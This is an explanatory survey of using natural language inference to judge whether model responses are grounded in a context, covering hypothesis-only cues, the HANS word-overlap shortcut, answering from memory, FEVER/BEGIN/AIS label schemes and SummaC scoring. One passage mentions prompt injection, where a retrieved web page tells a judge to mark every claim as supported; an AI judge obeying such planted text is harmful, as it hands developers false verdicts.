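The cues are stronger when language models write the hypotheses instead of crowdworkers. Proebsting and Poliak (2024), in *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, gave SNLI's instructions to GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B. Classifiers that saw only the hypotheses predicted the correct label 86% to 96% of the time, compared with 72% for SNLI's original hypotheses. GPT-4 used the phrase "swimming in a pool" in more than 10,000 contradictions. A judge trained on such examples without filtering may therefore learn mostly to recognize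 the wording another model tends to use for each label.

The problem also occurs outside NLI. In TruthfulQA-v2, models choose the truthful one of two answers to a question. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) reports that a small language model trained on the answers without the questions chose correctly 83% of the time.

### Do shared words count as entailment?

Models can also use both texts without comparing their meanings. Entailed hypotheses often repeat the premise's words, so a model might learn to label a hypothesis as entailed whenever all its words appear in the premise. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced a test set called HANS to detect this shortcut and two narrower versions of it.

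Take the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge" with two different premises:

- "The judge was paid by the actor." The actor is the one paying, so this is an entailment.
- "The actor was paid by the judge." Now the judge is paying, so the hypothesis doesn't follow.

Both premises consist of the same words, and both contain every word of the hypothesis. A model that only checks for shared words labels both pairs "entailment", which is right by luck for the first pair and wrong for the second. A model has to identify who paid whom to label both pairs correctly.

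The shortcut works well on ordinary data. Among the MultiNLI training pairs whose hypothesis only reuses words from the premise, McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 entailments and 261 other pairs, so the rule is right 89% of the time. In HANS, it is right exactly half the time. The set has 30,000 pairs, and McCoy and colleagues merged neutral and contradiction into "non-entailment" because it was often unclear which of them applied. (The judge paying the actor doesn't strictly rule out the actor also paying the judge.)

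"Right for the Wrong Reasons" tested four models trained on MultiNLI on the HANS dataset. All four answered "entailment" almost every time, so they did very well when that was correct and mostly scored below 10% when it wasn't. BERT, the best of them on MultiNLI at 84%, was wrong on every pair whose hypothesis swapped the premise's subject and object, as in "The doctor saw the lawyer" and "The lawyer saw the doctor". Crowdworkers also found HANS difficult, averaging 76%, but they did about equally well whether or not "entailment" was correct, so their mistakes didn't come from favoring that label.

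*Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) reports HANS results for a more recent prompted model, Gemma 3 1B, which scored 52.3%, close to chance. The overall score can't distinguish following shared words from guessing, and the model is very small, so the result is weak evidence about larger ones.

A judge with this shortcut would miss some serious errors, because responses based on a document reuse its words. If the context says that a supplier sued a company, the judge would accept a response that the company sued the supplier. It would also ignore conditions. Another HANS premise, "If the artist slept, the actor ran", does not entail "The artist slept". Similarly, a contract saying that the landlord keeps the deposit if the tenant damages the flat doesn't support the claim that the landlord keeps the deposit.

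### Does the model answer from memory?

Even if a prompted language model never trained on SNLI's labels, it can ignore the premise because it may already treat the hypothesis as true or false. *Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models* (2024) points out that this closely resembles the hypothesis-only problem but comes from the general text used in pretraining rather than from a labeled dataset.

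McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, tested this on LLaMA-65B, GPT-3.5 and PaLM-540B:

1. They asked each model whether the hypothesis on its own was true, false or unknown. If it answered "true", they assumed that it had probably seen the statement asserted in its training data.
2. They replaced the verb phrase in the premise with a random one, so that the premise no longer supported the hypothesis. For example, "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" became "George Bush resided in Texas", with the hypothesis that he is a politician from Texas.
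3. They counted how often the model still answered "entailment".

GPT-3.5 answered that a random premise entailed the hypothesis for 41.3% of the hypotheses it had labelled true and 18.8% of the others, a ratio of 2.2. The ratios for LLaMA and PaLM were 1.9 and 2.0. A manual check found that about 10% of the random premises did entail the hypothesis, so a few of these answers were right. Counting them as errors makes the error rates slightly too high, but doesn't obviously explain why the rates were roughly twice as high for hypotheses the model had labelled true.

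GPT-3.5 apparently relied on recalling facts about the names in the original pairs. When McKenna and colleagues replaced those names with other well-known ones, as in "Helsinki exports tons of Granny Smith", the share of real entailments it found fell from 92.3% to 55.3%, even though the logic stayed the same.

When McKenna and colleagues instructed GPT-3.5 to disregard whether the statements were true, its errors on the believed hypotheses fell only from 41.3% to 39.0%. Prompts for judges still depend on such instructions. One in *FlashAttention with Statistics* (2026) includes the instruction to use only the document and "never outside knowledge".

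Newer models follow the premises much better in at least one setting. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) tested 14 models on syllogisms, which are short arguments with two premises and a conclusion. The conclusion can follow from the premises even if it is unbelievable. Six of the models judged validity correctly more than 95% of the time. The smallest Llama models' answers matched the conclusion's believability more often than its validity, which suggests they relied on plausibility.

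But a syllogism is obviously a logic exercise, whereas checking an answer resembles ordinary fact-checking, where a model's knowledge is normally useful. The evidence on checking answers is less encouraging. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced the reference answers given to judges with different ones. The judges were supposed to grade by the reference, but they often failed to do so when it conflicted with what they knew. *Task Matters* (2025) found that GPT-4o also leaned toward its own knowledge in cases where it disagreed with human annotators about an answer. The paper suggests that the problem may be worse in GPT-5.2, but this is an extrapolation from how conflicting contexts affected that model on other tasks. All of these models are older than the best ones of late 2026.

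A judge that answers from memory can reject answers the context supports and accept answers it doesn't. Suppose an employee asks about notice periods and the company's handbook, which is the context, says six weeks. The judge may reject "six weeks" because four weeks is more usual. If the handbook doesn't mention notice periods, the judge may accept "four weeks" because that sounds right.

*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) defines two tests for a hallucination, a statement that a model has made up. Under the faithfulness test, a response fails if the reference doesn't support one of its claims. Under the factual-correctness test, it fails only if a claim contradicts the reference or is untrue. A correct answer with an extra detail that is true but absent from the reference therefore fails the first test and passes the second. A judge that uses its own knowledge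 may be applying the second test when the developer asked for the first.

### What do the countermeasures achieve?

The easiest countermeasure is to measure how much of a score requires the premise. Poliak and colleagues recommend doing this by reporting a hypothesis-only baseline for every new dataset and model. The same test works for a model used as a judge. If it relies on the context, it should lose its ability to tell good responses from bad ones when the context is removed. The test doesn't fix a model that ignores the premise or context, but it keeps readers from taking a high score as proof that the model compares the two texts.

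Removing the easy examples can create new cues. If researchers delete every contradiction containing "no", the word becomes a cue for entailment and neutral instead. Some cues also reflect real inference, such as "animal" in a hypothesis that follows from a premise about a dog. Gururangan and colleagues therefore suggest balancing cues across the labels. For Adversarial NLI, people instead wrote examples that fooled a current model, which makes simple cues less useful, but such examples cost more to collect.

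Other researchers change the training instead of the data. In *Don't Take the Premise for Granted* (2019), a second classifier predicts the label from the model's internal representation of the hypothesis, and training adjusts that representation to make the prediction harder. *HypoNLI* (2020) tests this kind of training and also tests removing some of the examples. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) gives less weight to examples with strong cues. Without this weighting, the model's accuracy on SNLI was only 0.2 points lower. This difference is weak evidence about whether the model relies less on cues, because SNLI's test set contains the same cues as its training set.

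To stop models from relying on shared words, McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like examples to MultiNLI's training set. Most of the models then did very well on HANS, and BERT's MultiNLI score rose slightly. But when the added examples included passive premises only in cases of non-entailment, BERT got every passive entailment example wrong. It had probably learned another shortcut, that a passive premise never entails anything.

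To stop a model from answering from memory, researchers can train it on premises that contradict common knowledge, so that memory gives the wrong answer. Cheng, Wang and Steedman (2025), in *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference*, show how this can leave a different shortcut in place. General words are usually more common than specific ones, and specific statements entail general ones, as "whisper" entails "talk". A model can therefore guess "entailment" whenever the hypothesis has the more common verb. Cheng and colleagues trained models on counterfactual but logically valid examples, then compared pairs where this pattern gives the right answer with pairs where it misleads. Higher scores mean that the model was better at separating entailments from other pairs:

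| Model | Pattern helps: before → after | Pattern misleads: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 74.0 → 85.2 | 61.7 → 62.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 8B | 73.5 → 80.8 | 65.0 → 62.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 65.3 → 83.6 | 57.2 → 58.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 84.3 → 85.3 | 70.6 → 69.7 |

Nearly all of the improvement came in cases where the pattern helps. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning* (Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder, 2025) reports another drawback: simple fine-tuning on counterfactual reasoning often damaged a model's existing knowledge.

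A simpler option is to replace names with placeholders such as "location X". McKenna and colleagues compared pairs where relying on memory would give the right label with pairs where it would give the wrong one. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, GPT-3.5 scored 85.0 on the first group and 10.8 on the second with the original names, and 67.1 and 18.8 with placeholders. The gap shrank mostly because the model did worse on the pairs where memory had helped.

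Altered contexts are probably more useful for testing a judge than for training one. A developer can change the six weeks in the handbook to nine, make the same change in the response, and check that the verdict stays the same. If only the context changes, the verdict should change to contradicted. However, *Task Matters* warns that forcing a model to follow its context blindly could make it more vulnerable to prompt injection, where a document contains instructions aimed at the model. For example, a retrieved web page could contain an instruction to mark every claim as supported.

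## How do the three labels become verdicts on a model's response?

To check a response, a developer uses the context as the premise and each claim in the response as a hypothesis. Entailment means that the context supports the claim, contradiction means that the context conflicts with it, and neutral means that the context does neither, so the claim is unsupported.

Suppose a patient asks a clinic's chatbot about appointments. The context is a passage from the clinic's website: "We are open Monday to Friday, 9 am to 5 pm. Dr Osei treats children." The chatbot replies that the clinic is open on Tuesday mornings and on Saturdays, and that Dr Osei speaks Spanish.

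| Claim | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The clinic opens on Tuesday mornings. | Supported | Tuesday falls between Monday and Friday. |
| The clinic opens on Saturdays. | Contradicted or unsupported | It depends on whether these are all the opening hours. |
| Dr Osei speaks Spanish. | Unsupported | The passage doesn't mention languages. |

Most people read opening hours as a complete list. On that closed-world reading, the passage contradicts the Saturday claim. But if the passage began "Our weekday hours are", the website might list weekend hours somewhere else, and the claim would be unsupported rather than contradicted. A search system often gives the model a few passages rather than a whole page, so the verdict can depend on where the system cut the page.

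Other contradictions also depend on something the premise leaves out. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2026), in *Explanation Generation for Contradiction Reconciliation with LLMs*, give the example of Cassie, who hates coffee but buys it every day. The two statements are compatible if her job includes buying coffee for her colleagues. The researchers asked models to reconcile 195 MultiNLI pairs that a different language model had labeled contradictions. An explanation succeeded if it didn't contradict the premise and adding it to the premise changed the label to entailment. GPT-5.6 Sol, the best of 13 models, succeeded for 63% of the pairs. People had disagreed about how to label these pairs in ChaosNLI, so clearer contradictions would probably be harder to reconcile.

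### Fact-checking against Wikipedia

Fact-checking researchers use almost the same three verdicts. Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018), in *FEVER*, presented a corpus of 185,445 claims, which annotators wrote by taking facts from Wikipedia and altering some of them. In a separate step, annotators searched Wikipedia for evidence and chose a label:

- **Supported:** the selected sentences give strong reason to believe that the claim is true.
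- **Refuted:** they give stronger reason to believe that it is false.
- **NotEnoughInfo:** no amount of information in Wikipedia could support or refute the claim, for example because it is too vague.

The kappa was 0.68, close to SNLI's 0.70, although these annotators also had to find the evidence.

NotEnoughInfo is a stronger statement than neutral because it covers a whole encyclopedia rather than just the premise. A judge checking a response usually sees only the passages a search system found, so "unsupported" may mean that the model invented the claim or that the search missed the right page.

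This also caused a problem for training, because claims labeled NotEnoughInfo had no evidence to serve as a premise. Thorne and colleagues paired them with a sentence from the most similar page or with a random sentence from Wikipedia. A model trained on random sentences might learn that "not enough information" means "about something else". It would be poorly prepared for the claim about Dr Osei, where the passage is about the right person but lacks the relevant fact.

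FEVER includes a case like the Saturday claim, in which a sentence describes Shakira as a Colombian singer and the claim is that she is Canadian. Thorne and colleagues advised annotators to choose NotEnoughInfo, because people can have two citizenships. Refuting the claim would require more explicit evidence, such as a report that Canada had denied her citizenship. By contrast, "Kauai is the oldest Hawaiian Island" does refute the claim that Fiji's largest island is Kauai, presumably because an island can't be in both places.

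Under the Shakira rule, the clinic's hours wouldn't refute the Saturday claim unless the website also said the clinic closes at weekends. That seems too strict for opening hours, since people publish them partly to show when a place is closed.

### Personas and conversations

A chatbot can contradict itself as well as a document. It may tell a user that it is a lawyer and, two questions later, that it is a doctor. One way to prevent this is to give the chatbot a persona, a short list of facts about its character, and treat that as the context. Welleck, Weston and colleagues (2018), in *Dialogue Natural Language Inference*, built a corpus for checking such chatbots. Annotators reduced each persona sentence to a basic fact such as "I, have pet, dog", and a program matched these facts to lines from conversations. The labels followed from the facts:

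- Two sentences with the same fact are an entailment. "It helps me focus for my chess tournaments" therefore entails "I like to play chess".
- Sentences with clashing facts are a contradiction, such as liking and disliking cooking, or having three sisters and four.
- Sentences about independent facts, such as a car and a pet, are neutral. So is any pair in which one sentence has no such fact, for example a greeting.

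Dialogue NLI defines contradiction more broadly than SNLI's instructions do. It includes any two statements "not likely to be said by the same persona", so "I'm a lawyer" contradicts "I'm a doctor" even though a few people are both. A network trained on SNLI labeled 47% of Dialogue NLI's verified test pairs correctly, compared with 90% for the same kind of network trained on Dialogue NLI. Welleck and colleagues attribute the gap to the difference between captions and conversation, but the change in definitions may also have contributed.

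Dziri, Rashkin and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Groundedness in Dialogue Systems*, studied chatbots that were supposed to base their replies on a passage from Wikipedia. Their benchmark, BEGIN, originally divided neutral into three categories. These were the results for its development set:

| Category | Share | Topic of the passage → reply |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 33.6% | Bob Ross, painter and television host → He was an American painter and television host. |
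| Hallucination | 32.2% | The Tucson area as a television market → It is one of the most visited US cities. |
| Generic | 27.5% | What a ski is → It seems you might like skiing in the winter. |
| Off-topic | 6.1% | Toyota's hybrid cars → Manufactured fibers began with rayon in France. |
| Contradiction | 0.6% | Three-year law degrees → Most law schools only offer a 10-year program. |

These chatbots invented things far more often than they contradicted the passage. After a pilot, Dziri and colleagues stopped separating contradictions from other unsupported information. The final version has three labels: fully attributable, not attributable and generic. "Not attributable" covers false statements, unverifiable ones and personal opinions, while "generic" covers replies too bland to convey new information.

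BEGIN's final labels look like the NLI labels but don't correspond to them. To use one existing training set, Dziri and colleagues converted "refuted" to "not attributable" and "not enough information" to "generic". But an invented detail about Tucson would be "not enough information" under the training set's labels and "not attributable" under BEGIN's. This mismatch may be one reason models trained on existing datasets did poorly on BEGIN.

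### Intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations

*On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) classified errors in summaries by where the material came from. Three trained annotators marked the unsupported words in one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles. Each article had one summary by a journalist and one by each of four programs.

An intrinsic hallucination misuses material from the article. For example, one program called Sadiq Khan the "former London mayor", although the article mentioned Khan and the office of mayor without indicating that he had held it. An extrinsic hallucination adds material that isn't in the article, as when another program renamed the politician Zac Goldsmith "Nigel Goldsmith".

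On a strict reading, the intrinsic error in these examples is only unsupported, because Khan could have been mayor at some earlier time. The extrinsic error, "Nigel", conflicts with the name in the article. Later researchers nevertheless equated intrinsic with contradicted and extrinsic with unsupported. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022), for example, defines intrinsic hallucinations as contradicting the source and extrinsic ones as impossible to verify from it. Rates of "extrinsic hallucination" from different papers may therefore measure different things.

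All three annotators found a hallucination in 73% to 79% of the programs' summaries, depending on the program, and in 77% of the journalists'. The journalists had often added true details, such as the year of an election, but more than 90% of the programs' extrinsic hallucinations turned out to be false when annotators checked Wikipedia and Google. Maynez and colleagues still argue that a summary may include outside information if it is true and makes the summary better.

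### "According to the source"

In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) proposed a framework called Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS). A statement *s* is attributable to a source *P* if a typical listener would agree with the sentence "According to *P*, *s*." The test doesn't classify errors.

The full definition also specifies some things that the NLI instructions left open:

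- The listener has to agree with "a chosen level of confidence". The RTE organisers had set no threshold for "most likely", whereas here the evaluator has to choose one.
- The listener interprets the statement at a particular time. This matters for "George Harrison died over 15 years ago", and it would have fixed the problem with the ages of the *Toolbox Murders* films.
- The statement includes what the conversation adds to its meaning. If a user asks how old Harrison was when his first solo album came out, "he was 25 years old" means that George Harrison was 25 when *Wonderwall Music* was released. Linguists call this fuller meaning an explicature.

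The source doesn't have to state Harrison's age, because a listener can work it out from the two dates it gives, his birth in February 1943 and the album's release in November 1968. Some cases need more outside knowledge. For example, to get the length of the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy from the running times of three films, a listener must know that those films make up the trilogy.

The test doesn't establish whether the source is right, and Rashkin and colleagues recommend assessing its quality separately. The test also doesn't require deciding whether the list of hours is complete, because "According to the website, the clinic opens on Saturdays" is wrong either way.

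Applied to the clinic, the different schemes would give roughly these results:

| Scheme | Opens on Tuesday mornings | Opens on Saturdays | Speaks Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | Supported | NotEnoughInfo | NotEnoughInfo |
| BEGIN, final version | Fully attributable | Not attributable | Not attributable |
| Maynez and colleagues | Faithful | Extrinsic | Extrinsic |
| Later intrinsic/extrinsic definition | Faithful | Intrinsic if the hours are complete, otherwise extrinsic | Extrinsic |
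| AIS | Attributable | Not attributable | Not attributable |

### Which verdicts count as failures?

A developer also has to decide which verdicts count against a response. This choice can change which system looks best. Maynez and colleagues used a BERT model trained on MultiNLI to label the news summaries. Their figures give the following failure rates if every summary that isn't entailed fails, and if only contradicted ones fail:

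| Who wrote the summaries | Not entailed | Contradicted |
|---|---|---|
| Program based on BERT | 58.2% | 20.4% |
| Program that can copy words from the article | 61.6% | 27.2% |
| Transformer without pretraining | 65.4% | 25.6% |
| Journalists | 67.2% | 20.0% |
| Convolutional network | 70.4% | 33.0% |

The journalists rank fourth under the first rule but first under the second. The labels are rough because the model was trained on pairs of sentences and then applied to whole articles. It is unlikely that a fifth of the journalists' summaries really contradicted the articles.

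**Every unsupported claim is a failure.** This rule suits tasks where the context should be the only source, such as summarizing a medical record, where an invented allergy is dangerous whether or not the record rules it out. The judge also doesn't have to decide whether a list in the context is complete. *TRUE* (2022), a collection of datasets for testing consistency checkers, applies this rule to FEVER by counting supported claims as consistent and all others as inconsistent. The drawback is that true and useful additions also fail, while copied text always passes. Maynez and colleagues point out that an article always entails its own first sentence, so a program could get a perfect score by repeating it.

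**Only contradiction is a failure.** This suits casual conversation, since a persona of a few sentences can't contain everything a character might say. Welleck and colleagues used it to choose between possible replies. A dialogue model first gave each reply a score, *s*. An NLI model then compared the reply with every persona sentence and recorded its highest confidence in a contradiction, *c*, or 0 if it found none. The new score was

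s − λ(s₁ − sₖ)c

where s₁ and sₖ are the original scores of the first and *k*th replies, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If λ and *c* are both 1, the top reply falls to the level of the *k*th. A neutral reply loses nothing. On a test set about things the character has, the share of top-ranked replies that contradicted the persona fell from 32.5% to 9.0%.

*Q²* (2021), a method for checking chatbots, uses the opposite rule on the same corpus. It treats neutral statements as inconsistent because a reply should be based on the persona or the earlier conversation. This makes sense if a chatbot invents a sister, but the corpus also labels "How are you today?" neutral toward "I drink espresso", and that greeting does not seem inconsistent. However, a rule that only penalizes contradictions would have missed nearly all the false or unverifiable information in BEGIN.

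**Reporting all three verdicts** is most useful when somebody will act on the result. The clinic's staff can correct the Saturday claim from their own website, but they have to ask Dr Osei about the other one. It also helps when documents disagree. *ETRACER* (Chu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that compares each sentence of a response with each sentence of the context and marks the context sentence as supporting, contradicting or irrelevant. The system can therefore show evidence both for and against a claim, which a single label can't.

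In a study with 30 users, people found 51.9% of the contradictions when the display marked both supporting and contradicting evidence, 27.9% when it only pointed to whole documents, and 23.4% when it marked only supporting evidence. Chu and colleagues suggest that seeing some support makes people think the check is complete, although the difference between 27.9% and 23.4% is small.

Contradictions may be rare in practice. In the 700 human-written answers that Chu and colleagues started from, annotators found 4,565 sentence pairs where the context supported the answer and only 94 where it contradicted the answer. The researchers had to construct another 3,246 contradictions to train and test their system.

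### Instructions that separate absence from contradiction

With a prompted language model, the rule is part of the instructions. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* tested how much the wording matters. The researchers had three small models each answer 300 questions from three datasets. The context was the dataset's short reference answer, such as "Paris".

A human annotator labeled all 900 answers using the factual-correctness test, which accepts true details that the reference doesn't mention. A second annotator labeled 300 of the answers, with a kappa of 0.81. Seven language models then judged the answers under different instructions:

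- The merged instruction defined a hallucination as anything "not supported by, or contradicted by, the reference answer". It told the judge not to use outside knowledge.
- The separating instruction explained that being absent from the reference is not the same as contradicting it. Correct extra details were acceptable, but false ones were not.

The annotator had accepted 499 answers and labeled the other 401 hallucinations. Adding up the results for the three models that wrote the answers gives these errors for four of the judges:

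| Judge | Merged: wrongly flagged | Merged: missed | Separating: wrongly flagged | Separating: missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 381 | 4 | 76 | 47 |
| GPT-5-mini | 255 | 15 | 58 | 66 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84 | 43 | 54 | 58 |
| Llama 3 8B | 216 | 108 | 26 | 260 |

With the merged instruction, GPT-5.4 flagged about three quarters of the answers the annotator had accepted. Extra details caused many of these errors. When the researchers removed such details from a set of answers, the judge flagged 23.2% of the acceptable ones, down from 52.9%.

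The separating instruction was also longer and included a series of questions for the judge to work through. To check whether this explained the improvement, the researchers wrote a short and a long version of each instruction for GPT-5-mini. The improvement came from the definition rather than the length. The model's kappa with the human labels was 0.41 for the short merged version and 0.31 for the long one, compared with 0.71 for the short separating version and 0.74 for the long one.

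The separating instruction had a large advantage because the human labels followed nearly the same definition, so the result doesn't show that the merged instruction is worse in general. Judges that flagged true additions were following the merged instruction, and the paper acknowledges that this may be the right test for summaries or answers based on retrieved documents. The merged instruction also prohibits outside knowledge, which a judge needs to tell whether an extra detail is false. The improvement therefore reflects both separating absence from contradiction and letting judges check facts from memory.

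The gap between GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 is harder to interpret. Under the merged instruction, Opus agreed much more closely with the annotator, but perhaps only because it accepted unsupported details that it should have flagged. A developer who wants to find every unsupported claim might prefer GPT-5.4, but nobody labeled the answers by that standard, so we can't tell whether it is better at this.

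The researchers also tried an NLI model, which flagged any answer whose probability of entailment was below 0.5. It wrongly flagged 468 of the 499 acceptable answers. One likely reason is that its premise was the reference answer without the question, and "Paris" alone doesn't entail "The capital of France is Paris". A developer who uses short reference answers should probably first combine each question and its reference answer into a full sentence.

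### How current tools get to two verdicts

Many tools that check whether a response is grounded in its context give only two verdicts. Databricks' *RetrievalGroundedness judge* returns "yes" if the response is grounded and "no" if it contains hallucinations. The chatbot's reply about the clinic would get a "no", and so would a reply whose only fault was the claim about Spanish. The judge's output also includes an explanation, which can quote passages that contradict a claim, but a developer who only counts the verdicts won't see it.

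*Grounded in Context* (Gerner, Madvil and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool from the company Deepchecks that uses an NLI model. The tool splits the response into claims, removes greetings and other text that makes no factual claim, and finds relevant passages for each remaining claim. It then uses only the probability of entailment. Gerner and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of method ignores the difference between neutral and contradiction.

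When a tool reduces three labels to two, the order of the steps can change the verdict. Suppose an NLI model gives the Tuesday claim a probability of 0.45 for entailment, 0.40 for neutral and 0.15 for contradiction (invented numbers). The claim is supported if the tool picks the most probable label first, but not supported if it first adds neutral and contradiction, because their total of 0.55 is higher than 0.45. Requiring an entailment probability of at least 0.5 has the same effect as adding the neutral and contradiction probabilities first.

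Even when a tool gives each claim only a pass or fail, the model still calculates the probability of contradiction. The tool can use that probability to decide which failed claims a person should look at first.

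## How is a long context and a many-sentence response scored?

An NLI model compares one short premise with one short hypothesis, but a judge may have to compare a long report with a fifteen-sentence summary. A developer therefore has to decide how much text to put in the premise and the hypothesis, and how to combine many scores into one verdict. The first attempts, on summaries of news articles, performed poorly.

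### Two early failures

Falke, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019), in *Ranking Generated Summaries by Correctness*, used NLI models to choose the most accurate of several summaries. According to *Falsesum* (2022), they had five candidate summaries from the same summarization program for each of 107 documents. An NLI model compared every sentence of the article with every sentence of a candidate, and they chose the candidate with the highest combined entailment score. Laban, Schnabel and colleagues note in *SUMMAC* (2021) that choosing summaries this way could increase the number of errors.

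Falke and colleagues also created an easier test with 373 sentences from news articles, each paired with one correct and one incorrect summary. The NLI model only had to give the correct summary a higher probability of entailment. The best of their five models did this 67.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Barrantes and Herudek (2020), in *Adversarial NLI for Factual Correctness in Text Summarisation Models*, repeated the test with newer models. RoBERTa got 78.6% right after training on MultiNLI, and 82.6% after further training on Adversarial NLI. It still made some serious errors. In one article, a man named Saleh talks about a masked militant who appears in beheading videos, and the model gave a higher probability of entailment to the summary in which Saleh himself appears in them.

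In *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019) used a whole article as the premise and one summary sentence as the hypothesis. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on consistent and inconsistent items, so a judge that always gives the same answer scores 50%. On 503 test pairs, BERT scored 51.5% after training on MultiNLI and 52.1% after training on FEVER. A checker they trained on whole articles did much better.

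Laban and colleagues attributed the failures to a mismatch in length, since developers were giving whole documents to models trained on pairs of sentences. Zhang, Xu and Perez-Beltrachini (2024) report in *Fine-Grained Natural Language Inference Based Faithfulness Evaluation for Diverse Summarisation Tasks* that premises in widely used NLI datasets average between 16 and 80 tokens, while documents in two summarization benchmarks average 439 and 2,566. In an example from Laban and colleagues, an NLI model gives a probability of 0.91 that an article entails a three-sentence summary, although nothing in the article supports the third sentence. When the same model compares single sentences, it gives no sentence in the article a probability above 0.04 of entailing the summary's third sentence.

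This explanation fits the result of Kryściński and colleagues, but not that of Falke and colleagues, who had already split both texts into sentences. The models Falke's group tested were probably too weak, which would explain why newer ones did much better on the same 373 sentences.

### Take the maximum, then the mean

The method that Laban and colleagues proposed, SummaC, is simple:

1. Split the context and the response into sentences.
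2. Use an NLI model to get the probability of entailment for every pair of a context sentence and a response sentence.
3. For each response sentence, keep only the highest probability, which comes from the context sentence that supports it best.
4. Average these maximums to get a score for the whole response.

The response passes if its score is above a threshold. Step 3 makes sense because a claim needs support from only one place in the context, and most other sentences will be about something else.

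Suppose a clinic's website says, "The clinic is open Monday to Friday. Dr Osei treats children. Dr Osei works only on Tuesdays." A chatbot gives a response of three sentences, the last of which is made up. An NLI model might give these probabilities of entailment (the numbers are invented):

| Context sentence | The clinic is open on Wednesdays. | Dr Osei sees children. | Dr Osei speaks Spanish. |
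|---|---|---|---|
| The clinic is open Monday to Friday. | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Dr Osei treats children. | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.03 |
| Dr Osei works only on Tuesdays. | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| **Highest in the column** | **0.97** | **0.98** | **0.03** |

The mean of the bottom row is 0.66, so with a threshold of 0.5 the response passes, even though a third of it is made up. A developer who used the minimum, 0.03, would reject the response and see which sentence caused the problem. One low score lowers the mean less in a longer response. If nine sentences score 0.98 and one scores 0.03, the mean is almost 0.89.

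A different response might have "On Tuesdays, the clinic has a doctor who treats children" in place of the sentence about Spanish. This is true, but it takes two sentences of the context to show it, because no single one mentions both Tuesdays and children. The three probabilities for the new sentence might be 0.02, 0.15 and 0.20, so its maximum is only 0.20 and the method wrongly treats it as unsupported. The context supports this whole response, but the mean rises only from 0.66 to 0.72. The minimum is 0.20, so the stricter rule rejects an accurate response.

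Kryściński and colleagues had objected to comparing single sentences for this reason. In one of their examples, an article first says that the mother of a quadriplegic man can't yet be extradited, then that police took Nyia Parler, 41, into custody. A program summarized this as "Quadriplegic man Nyia Parler, 41, left in woods for days can not be extradited." A judge has to read both sentences of the article to work out that Parler is the mother.

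### Mean or minimum?

Laban and colleagues found that taking the mean of the sentence scores worked better on their benchmark than taking the minimum, with a balanced accuracy of 72.1% compared with 68.8%. The minimum is still the right rule in principle, because a response is fully supported only if every sentence in it is.

One likely reason is that a single mistake by the NLI model can determine the minimum. If the model wrongly rejects 5% of supported sentences, and these mistakes are independent, it will reject at least one sentence in 54% of fully supported fifteen-sentence responses (1 − 0.95¹⁵ ≈ 0.54). One such mistake lowers the mean only slightly.

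The benchmark is also a poor test of whether to use the mean or the minimum of the sentence scores, because its summaries are short. Some come from XSum, a dataset of BBC articles with one-sentence summaries, for which the mean and the minimum are the same. Summaries from CNN/Daily Mail, the other main source of news summaries, averaged fewer than three sentences in a later collection. One fabricated sentence lowers the mean much less in a fifteen-sentence response than in summaries this short.

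SENTLI, a similar method from 2022, has a "soft" version that uses the mean and a "hard" version that uses the minimum. *Revisiting text decomposition methods for NLI-based factuality scoring of summaries* (Glover, Fancellu and colleagues, 2022) lists results of 73.3% and 73.5% for the two versions on the same benchmark, so the choice hardly mattered there.

### A learned alternative to the maximum

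Keeping only the highest probability makes the score sensitive to a single error. Laban and colleagues therefore built a second version of SummaC that uses all the probabilities for a response sentence. It divides the range from 0 to 1 into 50 equal bins and counts how many probabilities fall into each. With five bins, the probabilities 0.02, 0.98, 0.43 and 0.00 would become the counts 2, 0, 1, 0, 1. A small trained layer converts the counts into one score for the sentence, and the method averages the sentence scores as before. Because the layer has so few parameters, 10,000 examples were enough to train it. These came from the artificial errors that Kryściński and colleagues had made by swapping names and numbers or adding negations.

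These are the results on the six datasets of the benchmark, with a separate threshold for each:

| Method | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Whole article as premise, whole summary as hypothesis | 61.3% |
| QuestEval, which compares answers to questions about both texts | 69.4% |
| SummaC with maximum and mean | 72.1% |
| SummaC with the learned layer | 74.4% |

The average combines datasets with very different gains. On the data from Kryściński and colleagues, the maximum-and-mean version scored 83.8%, compared with 61.3% for whole articles. On the XSum summaries annotated by Maynez and colleagues, it scored 58.4%, compared with 57.5% for whole articles. XSum's summaries rephrase and combine more of the article, so a single article sentence is less likely to support them.

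The table also overstates the benefit of splitting, because the model in the first row was trained only on MultiNLI. SummaC's model was also trained on VitaminC, a fact-checking dataset in which similar pieces of evidence differ in whether they support a claim. When Laban and colleagues gave whole articles and whole summaries to SummaC's model, it scored 72.1%, the same as with maximum and mean. For a model trained only on MultiNLI, splitting raised the score from 56.4% to 70.3%. Splitting therefore helped a model that couldn't handle long premises, but better training data raised the score about as much without splitting.

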